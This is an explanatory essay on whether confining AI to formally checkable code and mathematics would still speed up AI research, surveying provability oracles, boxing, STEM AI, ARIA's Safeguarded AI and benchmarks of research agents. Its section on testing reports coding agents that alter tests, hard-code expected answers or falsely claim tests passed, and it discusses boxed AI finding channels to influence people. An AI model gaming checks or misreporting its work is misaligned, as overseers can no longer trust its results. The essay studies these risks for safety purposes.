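# Would an AI Confined to Code and Mathematics Still Speed Up AI Research?

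## The proposal to confine AI to checkable work, and the objection to it

In AI safety, confinement means limiting an AI to tasks or outputs that people can check before they use them. The usual candidates are mathematics, computer programs and circuit design, because a machine can do much of the checking. Proponents worry that AI systems more capable than people might pursue goals their makers never intended, and that nobody yet knows how to rule this out by training or inspection. An AI that can only output proofs for a machine to read has little opportunity to mislead anyone.

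One objection to this proposal is that machine learning research consists largely of writing programs and running experiments with measured results. If so, an AI restricted to checkable work could still help its owners build more capable systems sooner, and those systems need not be restricted.

### Why a proof needs no trusted author

A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact symbolic language, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a small trusted program that accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro based a safety proposal on proof checking. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose checker is only 300 lines long and runs in time proportional to the length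 of the proof. A programmer can read that checker in an afternoon, so people can trust the proof without understanding the neural network that found it, which may contain billions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If every step offers two choices, a proof of 40 steps has 2⁴⁰ candidates, about 1.1 trillion. A prover that can split the problem into two halves of 20 steps has only 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ to search, about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to be good at this kind of search and at guessing where to split the problem. They do not require the AI to be aligned, meaning that its goals match those of its makers, because a false theorem has no valid proof.

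Testing gives weaker assurance than proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, but users got round its safety precautions within a day. A proof covers every case within the specification (the exact statement of what a program or circuit must do) but nothing outside it, so the people who write the specification still have to get it right.

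### Proposals that confine the AI

The most extreme version appears in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, and his co-writers on the explanatory website Arbital. The article presents it as the end point of a conversation. Alice suggests building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety will depend on how well its makers can give it that one stable aim. Alice then moves it to a sealed chamber on the Moon, wraps it in layers of simulation and cuts its answers down to a few bits. Each time, Bob finds a remaining channel through which the AI could affect the world, such as the person who reads the answer. Finally, Alice proposes an AI that produces proofs of theorems fixed in advance, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. A verifier reads each proof and outputs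 a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier.

Bob agrees that this might work but objects that it is useless. Alice answers that the machine could settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. But in Bob's field, the theory of safe AI, most of the work is thinking up the right theorems rather than proving them. If Alice also lets the machine suggest theorems, it regains a rich channel for influencing the design of future AI. A companion page, *Relevant limited AI*, describes the general difficulty as the open problem of finding an AI limited enough to be much safer, yet able to do some task that would help prevent a catastrophe. According to that page, nobody has proposed a plan that would save the world given only a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable.

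That doubt is strongest against a machine whose whole output is one bit. A looser confinement that allows verified programs or circuits recovers much of the lost usefulness, but people could also use that output to build AI. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a reply to an essay that argued humanity would probably not survive superintelligent AI, proposes an option between these two. Its AI would be boxed, with very few ways to affect the outside world, and would solve mathematically specified problems through interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier repeatedly questions a powerful but untrusted prover, whose answers either convince the verifier or expose a false claim.

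In 2020, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed STEM AI, which would confine AI by subject matter. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to make sure it did not reason about anything outside that sandbox. He mainly hoped to avoid a system that models humans and so learns how to trick them. The sandbox includes more than work a machine can check, since his examples of what STEM AI might be good for include protein folding and nanotechnology. He acknowledged that a model that considers only matters inside the sandbox could still create models that consider matters outside it. He also acknowledged that STEM AI cannot help align AI with human concerns because it avoids them, so its technology might make advanced AI much easier to build without making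 it any more likely to be aligned.

### Proposals that demand proofs

Several better-known proposals also rely on proof, but they differ from confinement because they would let AI work on almost anything, provided that its output comes with a guarantee.

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to be proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. They divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI may do most of this, but people control the specification, with AI assistance, and the AI never writes the proof checker. The scheme also covers hardware such as DNA synthesis machines, drones and the chips that run AI, which would operate only with a proof that the action complies with their rules.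 An AI under this scheme could design a molecule or fly an aircraft, which a rule confining AI to code and mathematics would forbid.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues give a definition that covers this scheme and several others. A "guaranteed safe" AI system has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that holds for all inputs, or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier uses more computation. The definition includes a world model because most of the harms in question happen outside the computer. To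 show that an AI will not injure anyone, the verifier needs some account of which actions lead to injury. An AI confined to pure mathematics would have little need for a world model.

Safeguarded AI is the largest attempt to put this into practice of the proposals described here. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research, backs it with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*. David "davidad" Dalrymple designed the programme. His *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2023) granted that formally verifying a fully general AI may be impossible, but proposed that people could use such an AI to develop specifications and then certifiable solutions to ambitious tasks. The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple 2024), turned this into a workflow with a "gatekeeper". AI models help experts write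 a mathematical model of a system such as an electricity grid, together with a safety specification. Other AI models train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below a chosen limit under every condition the mathematical model allows. A formally verified checker examines the proof, and the operators deploy the controller only if the proof passes.

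Dalrymple did hope for a wider agreement to restrict how people use frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Governments and companies would use it only inside arrangements that provide quantitative guarantees, until the world had defences against rogue AI. He thought such an agreement might hold if those defences took less than 15 years and the guaranteed uses yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. The agreement would restrict how AI could lead to action, but the intended uses still included grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

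The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so paying a separate team to develop specialised AI for the workflow no longer made sense. Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director, reports in a new thesis of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*) that the £18 million meant for machine learning has gone to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a round of applications from 4 September to 31 October 2026.

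Dalrymple also touched on the objection in his interview, though he did not present it as one. He said that AI companies want hard new tasks on which to train their next models, and that a proof checker is well suited to training because it is much harder for an AI to game than a set of test cases. ARIA would release its tools openly so that the companies could train models with them. He thought both sides would benefit, since models trained with the tools would be better at using them. This training would also make general-purpose models, which are trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, better at formal reasoning.

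Requiring proofs does not by itself keep AI out of AI research. A faster training program can come with a valid proof that it computes what it should, but that proof does not cover what people later train with it. Tegmark and Omohundro's full scheme would address this in hardware, with chips that run only programs with a proof of safety. They add that controlling chips and chip factories could limit how fast frontier AI develops.

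### How a large model is made

A large language model is a neural network with a very large number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its makers collect text and program code in bulk, filter it, and cut it into short pieces known as tokens. Engineers write the software that defines the network and spreads the work over many specialised chips. Then the training run begins. For each position in the text the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the software measures how wrong it was. The usual measure, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text:

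L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

θ stands for all the parameters, N for the number of tokens and xᵢ for the token at position i. A token that the network gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.61. The software calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter slightly to reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Tegmark and Omohundro attribute the power of neural networks to this step. Because the loss varies smoothly with the parameters, the software can use its slope to find an improvement, whereas a search through all possible Python programs would have no slope to follow.

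A model can do well on its training text partly by memorising it, so researchers also compute the validation loss, which is the model's prediction error on text it was not trained on. This gives them a single number for comparing two versions of a design, with lower being better.

Most of the arithmetic in a training run is multiplying large tables of numbers. A kernel is a small program that performs one such calculation on an AI chip. A faster kernel gives the same result in less chip time, so the same budget buys a longer run or a larger model. Researchers also test changes to the network, the data or the training procedure in smaller runs before they commit to an expensive one. These trials use research compute, the chips and chip time available for experiments, which is a separate resource from researchers' labour. Algorithmic progress occurs when a trial finds a method that reaches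 the same capability with less computation.

After the main training run, developers train the model further, partly on examples and ratings from people and partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that an automatic check accepts, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. Finally, they test the model on collections of problems and look for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release it.

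### The objection in four premises

The objection has four premises and a conclusion. Parts of it appear separately in the literature, and the version below is a reconstruction that joins them.

1. Machine learning research is largely code and measurement.
2. An AI limited to checkable software work can do much of that research.
3. Doing the research faster makes AI progress materially faster.
4. The systems that come out of the research need not be confined.

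Confining an AI to checkable work therefore leaves much of the risk from advanced AI in place, or moves it from the confined system to the development of its successors.

The argument assumes, in the proposals' favour, that the checker is sound, the specification is right, and the confined AI never escapes or deceives anyone. Its owners ask for a faster kernel or a training method that gives a lower validation loss, receive a correct answer and use it. The argument also doesn't require recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that is in turn better at building AI, because a single speed-up would already make unconfined systems arrive sooner.

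Each premise could be false even if the others were true. The second would be doubtful if research consisted mostly of code but still depended on a few judgements about which experiments are worth running. The third would be weaker if a confined AI wrote excellent code but the experiments had to wait for research compute. The fourth is about what companies and governments choose to do, and a rule about how the AI's output may be used could make it false.

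Hubinger's worry about STEM AI comes closest to the conclusion, although it was about powerful technology in general and did not single out code. Yudkowsky has Bob say that an oracle that immediately writes the code for an AI that acts in the world is as useful as that AI, and no easier to build safely. *Relevant limited AI* states the fourth premise directly: humanity lacks the coordination to develop only one kind of AI indefinitely, and a provability oracle has no obvious use that would stop other people from building the other kinds.

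## What "verifiable" and "confined" can mean

"Verifiable" can mean that a computer can check a piece of work by following a proof, running some test cases or computing a score. These checks support very different conclusions. "Confined" is just as ambiguous, because a rule can restrict what an AI learns from, what it produces, or what people do with the result.

### Proved, tested and measured

Take a program P that turns an input x into an output P(x). Its specification usually has a precondition, which lists the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes an acceptable output. To prove P correct is to give a proof checker a valid proof of this statement:

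for every x, if Pre(x) holds, then Post(x, P(x)) holds.

The statement covers even permitted inputs that nobody thought of, but it assumes that the checker is sound and that the compiler and the chip handle the program correctly.

Testing P means choosing a finite list of inputs, running the program on each, and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. The list nearly always covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need 585 years to try them all. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing can typically show that bugs are present but not that they are absent. One of its examples is Shellshock, a security hole that survived for 25 years in Bash, a standard component of Unix systems. An AI may also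 try to pass the tests without doing the task. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) describes coding agents that change the tests, write the expected answers into the program, or claim that tests have passed when they have not.

Measurement is for work that has no single right answer. An automatic scorer is a program that runs a candidate solution and returns a number, such as a running time or a validation loss, without human judgement. The developers keep the candidate with the better number. They know for certain only that this candidate got this score on this run. Another run may give a different score because the chip was busy or because training began from different random numbers. They also cannot tell from the score how far the candidate is from the best possible one.

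### Training data, output and use

Hubinger's STEM AI proposal would restrict training data to science, engineering and mathematics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends a much milder restriction, in which shared filters keep weapons-related material out of training data.

The provability oracle restricts output instead. The AI may have learned from anything, but it can release only proofs that pass a checker. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, imposed a rule like this for practical reasons. They had Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, use Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, to prove theorems about programs. The model could only fill in the proof. Their software rejected any submission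 that changed even one byte of the theorem or relied on an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Limits on use bind people. A contract could forbid customers to develop AI with the output, or chips could refuse to run unapproved programs, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. "An AI confined to code" could therefore mean any of the following:

| System | Training data | Permitted output | Permitted use |
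|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained from scratch on programs | Code only | Anything | Anything |
| General-purpose model behind a proof checker | Broad | Programs with an accepted proof | Anything |
| General-purpose model behind an automatic scorer | Broad | Programs that improve a score | Anything |
| Coding assistant with a restrictive licence | Broad | Any code | Any software except AI |

Only the licence mentions AI research. A government could add the same restriction to the other three systems, but somebody would have to enforce it as a separate rule.

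### A sorting routine

Suppose a confined AI writes a routine for sorting lists, with a proof that it meets its specification. The specification should require that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the same items as the input. If whoever writes the specification forgets the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, since an empty list is never out of order. One task of this type, set by Bursuc and colleagues, asks for a heap, a structure that stores items so that the smallest or largest is easy to remove, and for a proof that removing the items one at a time yields a sorted list.

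The proof does not cover running time or memory unless the specification includes them. AI companies sort data, as nearly everyone who writes software does, so a correct sorting routine spares them a few bugs but has a negligible effect on AI development.

### A proved kernel

Now suppose that the AI writes a kernel for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A reference version takes only a few lines. It computes each entry of the product of A and B from the textbook definition,

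Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Bₖⱼ,

using three nested loops, and anyone who knows the definition can see that it is right. It is also slow, because it fetches the same numbers from memory over and over. The AI's version cuts the matrices into blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, shares them among many parallel units, and adds the products in a different order. It may run to hundreds of lines that few people could follow. The theorem to prove is:

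for all A and B of the permitted sizes, fast(A, B) = reference(A, B).

Serbanuta and colleagues obtained proofs of this form for ordinary programs, including a proof that a loop that reverses the digits of an integer always gives the same result as a short recursive definition.

Rounding makes the kernel a little harder to specify. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 is 1. A kernel that reorders the additions may therefore differ from the reference in the last digits, so the specification has to limit the difference instead of requiring equality, but that limit can still be stated and proved exactly.

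Assume that the proof is perfect. The kernel gives an acceptable answer for every pair of matrices. It also makes training cheaper. If matrix multiplication takes a fraction f of the chip time in a run, and the new kernel is s times as fast as the one it replaces, the run needs less chip time by a fraction

f × (1 − 1/s).

With f = 0.4 and s = 1.25, the saving is 8%, or $8 million on a run that costs $100 million.

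The proof is equally valid whether A and B hold measurements for a weather forecast or the parameters of an unrestricted model. A stricter proof checker wouldn't change this, because the proof shows only that the kernel meets its specification, which doesn't cover how people use the kernel. The specification's author can't easily add that, because the specification describes a function from two matrices to a third, and "Nobody will train a dangerous model with this kernel" is a prediction about people. The theorem also doesn't cover the kernel's speed, which is the reason anyone wants it and which engineers measure by timing the program.

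### A better training recipe

A training recipe includes choices such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step and how the adjustments shrink during the run. Suppose the AI proposes a new schedule for these adjustments and the validation loss falls from 2.50 to 2.48. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so the typical p has risen from 8.2% to 8.4%.

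The scorer has checked the loss on one body of text that was meant to be kept out of training. The gain might be no larger than the usual variation between runs, or it might disappear in a larger model. Some of the text might have got into the training data anyway. The loss is also a poor guide to how the improved model will behave when people use it. But if the gain is real and the new recipe reaches the old loss with less computation, the recipe is algorithmic progress by definition.

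A rule that admits anything with an automatic score would allow this result, but a rule that admits only proved output would exclude it, because nobody can generally prove in advance that a new recipe will lower a large model's loss. Even under the stricter rule, researchers could think of the recipe themselves, ask the AI for a program that provably implements it, and measure the results without the AI.

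### A reward model

A model fresh from its main training run continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The standard remedy, as Yao describes it, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train the model further against a reward model that has learned from human preferences. A reward model is a network that gives each answer a score r. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the scores to fit their choices, usually with the formula

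P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater will prefer A.

A program can count how often the reward model agrees with the human raters, but the count takes their ratings as the standard. If the raters overlooked a mistake, the reward model may learn to overlook it too, and the count will not reveal this. Developers also need new ratings when models begin to give answers unlike those the raters saw. A confined AI could improve the software that trains the reward model, but it could not replace the raters' judgement. Developers use feedback from other AI models in place of some human ratings, but a rule that admits only checkable output would exclude that feedback too, because no machine can check it. Confinement would therefore slow this example the most of the four.

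### Who writes the specification, and who can read it

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows how a correct proof can certify a useless program. The task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is at least zero. A program that always returns 0 therefore passes verification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

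They also reproduced another team's method, in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked such things as whether the program terminates but had proved nothing general about its output. Vempaty and colleagues blame using the acceptance rate as a measure of quality, since the method's prompt did not ask for postconditions. Their own system requires every program to refer to a separately written specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications would explain this, although errors in the tests or in the translation out of Dafny could also contribute.

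As of spring 2026, AI was worse at writing specifications than at writing programs. Serbanuta and colleagues cite results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on VeriContest, a benchmark of competition problems. Working from an English description, the model wrote a correct program on the first attempt for 92% of the problems and a correct specification for 48%. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from a different language.

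People could write the specifications themselves, but those for large systems may be too long for anyone to read with confidence. *MAGS* (2026) describes a compromise in which AI agents write definitions of what counts as safe and people audit a random 20% of them. The system then freezes the definitions so that the agents writing the proofs cannot weaken them. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate all 1,007 VeriContest specifications in a new form. Test cases confirmed 658 of them, and an AI agent reviewed the rest, some only by sampling, and found none that were wrong or weakened. Such reviews may well be accurate, but if one AI writes the specification and another approves it, people are relying on AI judgement, which proof checking was supposed to make unnecessary.

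Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification derives guarantees from complete sets of symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, a prover would need more accurate data about the state of the world than anyone is likely to have. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that one biological proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

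Defenders of formal methods have granted many of these points. They reply that past neglect of these methods is a poor guide to their future, because AI is becoming much better at mathematics and the world will soon face much more powerful adversaries. They also argue that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. It is fairly easy to state in symbols that a program never reads outside its own memory, or that only the holders of certain keys may enter a system. Critics answer that nobody can state in symbols that a system refuses to help terrorists spread a virus, or even that a picture contains a dog.

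Dickson's argument is an objection to schemes that would use proofs to govern laboratories and aircraft. It is a much weaker objection to confining an AI to code and mathematics, where the rules are complete because people made them up. For the same reason, this confinement does little to slow the parts of AI development that have exact definitions. Matrix multiplication can be specified in one line, but good behaviour in a general-purpose model has no specification. A proof requirement would therefore allow a faster matrix multiplication kernel long before anyone could prove that the model trained with it is safe.

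### How well AI now writes proved code

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having an AI write a program from a human-written specification, along with a proof that the program meets it. He contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which the AI works from a plain-English description and may leave bugs. He reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, from a benchmark he produced with Bursuc and colleagues. These rates count a task as solved if any of the nine models tested could solve it. The best single model managed 68% in Dafny, 31% in Rust and 18% in Lean. Dafny hands much of the proving to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to choose the proof steps.

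The Lean figure dates from 2025 and is now badly out of date. Yao, whose thesis Tegmark supervised, gave 423 of the Lean tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the original setup, with five attempts and no extended reasoning, it solved 24.6%. He then let it reason at length, search Lean's library of known theorems, and learn from its failures in one continuous conversation. With up to 50 calls to the model, it solved 95.0%. This figure is not directly comparable with Tegmark's 27% because Yao chose a subset of the tasks, but both of Yao's results come from the same tasks and the same model.

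VeriContest shows a similar change. Its makers reported in May 2026 that the best model, given both the program and the specification, produced an acceptable proof on the first attempt for 14% of the problems. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had proofs of all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in about 35 hours for $1,792. The two results are not directly comparable. The October team works for the firm that built the verification tool, its proofs were in Lean instead of the benchmark's own system, and the model could submit each proof up to 40 times. However, most proofs passed on the first submission, and when the team tested Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's own protocol on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it failed on only one. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the model.

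These problems are small. Most of the tasks used by Bursuc and colleagues take fewer than 100 lines of code, and a comparison of benchmarks in *P³* (2026) lists mainly short exercises and competition problems, with only a few drawn from real software. Human experts have proved much larger programs correct, including a C compiler and the core of an operating system, but this took great effort. If AI reduces that effort, a rule that demands proofs becomes easier for developers to accept, and proved kernels become easier to obtain.

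### Running the program instead of the network

Tegmark's wider proposal is to have the most powerful networks discover algorithms and write them out as verified software, and then to deploy only the software, not the networks. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, he gave a toy example. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automatic method to turn what it learned into a Python program, and proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger fraction of their knowledge this way.

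Replacing a network with a verified program would also reduce what the deployed system can do. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark imagines that a colleague has found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. He argues that nobody would put the colleague on board to steer, because people would have the algorithm written as code and verify the code. Such a program can only steer rockets, whereas a network that devised it might be able to do much more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists converting learned algorithms into code among the approaches to AI that is "safe by design", but warns that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

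The reduction applies to what people deploy, but the network still exists, and its owners can use it to write a training kernel after the rocket work is done. If Tegmark's conjecture is right, such a network's knowledge about building other networks should also become easier to export as the network grows more capable.

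## How much of machine learning research is code with a score

The objection's first premise is that machine learning research is largely code and measurement. Much of it is, since researchers write programs and compare validation losses every day. But they also choose what to study, work out why an experiment failed and decide which results deserve a larger run. It is much less clear that a machine can check any of these decisions and explanations.

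### From the question to the large run

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if it trained on easy documents before hard ones. She chose this question over many others and stated it in English, and no program can check whether she chose well. Next she has to propose a method, such as ranking the documents by how well a small model predicts them and training the large model on them in that order. She could write this plan as a paragraph or directly as a change to the training program, but she can't score it until she has run it.

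The code that sorts the documents is easier to check. Tests can confirm that it neither loses nor repeats a document, and a timer shows whether it leaves the chips idle. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, are already good at this kind of work. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) compares 16 coding agents on 32 tasks that involve making a program faster. Most of the resulting programs were correct, and the two agents built on Anthropic's Claude models each at least doubled the speed on 22 or more tasks.

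To run the experiment, researchers use scripts that reserve chips, start the job and restart it when a machine fails. A program can check whether the job has finished. Debugging also yields code, but some bugs are much harder to notice than a crash. If the sorting code accidentally puts validation documents into the training data, the validation loss looks better than it should. Measuring fits the premise best, because a short program can compute the validation loss as a single number.

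If the loss falls, the new order may have helped, or the last documents in the sequence may have happened to resemble the validation text. Further runs can separate these explanations, but only if somebody thinks of the second one. The researcher's company then has to decide whether to use the method in a run that costs millions of dollars, and it would learn the right decision only after paying for that run.

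| Stage | Product | Is it code? | Is there an automatic scorer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | A sentence | No | No |
| Proposing a method | A plan | Sometimes | Only after the experiment |
| Writing the code | A program | Yes | Yes, tests and a timer |
| Running it | Scripts, settings and logs | Mostly | Yes, for whether the job finishes |
| Debugging | A corrected program | Yes | For crashes, less so for silent errors |
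| Measuring | A number | Yes, the program that computes it | Yes, once somebody has chosen the measure |
| Interpreting | A claim about causes | No | No |
| Deciding what to scale up | A spending decision | No | Only after the large run |

Half of these stages produce code and have an automatic check of some kind, but the count depends on how finely one divides the work. *MLR-Bench* (2025), a set of 201 research tasks for AI agents, uses four stages: generating an idea, writing a proposal, carrying out and analysing the experiment, and writing the paper. It grades them with a language model rather than a mechanical check. No such count shows how much of a researcher's time each stage takes or which stage delays progress.

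### One round of autoresearch

In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder, released a program called autoresearch that joins the middle stages into a loop. An AI agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model. The blog techntrek (2026) describes the rules. The agent may edit one file, train.py, which defines the network and the training procedure. It may not change the file that loads the data, install new software or change the scorer. Each run gets exactly five minutes of chip time, which allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

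The score is the validation loss converted into bits per byte. If L is the average loss per token and b the average number of bytes in a token, then

bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2).

The conversion matters because the agent may change the token vocabulary. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well. Measuring loss per byte makes models with different vocabularies comparable.

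*AutoResearch Explorer*, a website that presents the code, lists four steps in a round: the agent reads the code, edits train.py, runs the experiment, and keeps or discards the edit. In an invented example, the current version has a loss of 2.80 and its tokens average 4 bytes, so its score is 2.80 / (4 × 0.693), or 1.010. To test whether the training procedure shrinks its adjustments too early, the agent changes one line so that they stay large for longer. After five minutes of training, the loss is 2.77 and the score is 0.999, so the agent keeps the edit. In the next round, it adds two layers to the network. Each training step now takes longer, so the model gets through less text in five minutes, and the score is 1.004. The agent discards the extra layers and starts the next round from the version that scored 0.999.

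Karpathy left the loop running for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time, a yield of about 3%. When he applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster.

An AI allowed to release only programs that improve a score could run this whole loop. But Karpathy decided beforehand that small language models were worth improving, set the measure and the five-minute limit, and afterwards chose to try the changes on a larger model.

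### The case that research is mostly engineering

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research* that most of the field advances in roughly this way. His position gives him both a close view of the work and a commercial interest in it. He thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, and less like discovering general relativity. Occasionally somebody has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The rest of the time, people take a system that works, make it larger, fix what breaks and make it larger again. Much other research consists of repeating an experiment with different settings, and an AI can choose which settings to vary. Clark concludes that even a fairly uncreative AI could push the field forward, though more slowly than one with new ideas.

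He supports this with rapid gains on several tests of research skills. In CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code, and the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Progress was slower on PostTrainBench, where an agent further trains a small model, after its main training run, to do well on a set of tests. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, against 51% for the versions made by the models' own developers.

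These results strongly support the second premise, that a confined AI can do the checkable work, but they are weaker evidence for the first. Every one of these tasks has an automatic scorer, because a task without one rarely becomes a benchmark, so high scores don't measure what share of research has a scorer. Clark notes that kernel design suits AI unusually well because the results are easy to verify, and he doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas. He thinks AI can automate a vast part of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but leaves open how much of AI research it can automate.

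### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied research without a scorer. They found two teams with finished but unpublished papers, gave an AI agent each paper's central question, and asked each team to review what the agent wrote. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to design a detector for models that work on tables, to warn when the data reaching a model no longer resemble its training data.

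Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for chips, and web access. The reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a leading conference's scale, which runs from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

Engineering did not hold the agents back. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty chip servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People had to patch one bug in the agents' software, but otherwise only handled logistics, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of eleven colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

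The agents also began with good ideas. Both reviewers recognised their own early approaches among the agents' first hypotheses. The problems began once the agents had results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The detector agent tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, mostly on small or artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

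Of the stages in the table, the agents managed all those from writing the code to measuring, and they proposed reasonable methods. They failed at interpreting results and deciding what to pursue. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, some of the team write that such research is hard to automate because success is often not immediately clear or verifiable, so a researcher must judge when to backtrack or try something unconventional.

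This distinction could eventually weaken if an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, because developers could then use its verdicts as a reward in training, even for open-ended research. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether that reviewer is reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. Even with a reliable reviewer, the reward would depend on an AI's judgement rather than a mechanical check.

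Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The core team also discloses that some of its members were already known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon escape human control. The team repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Stronger models have come out since, so the result describes mid-2026. A more lasting uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is improving an already defined score.

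### What agents find when there is a score

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on eight chips in as little time as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Contestants don't have to choose a research question, and anyone can check a record by running the program. If research were only a search for better scores, AI agents should excel at this contest.

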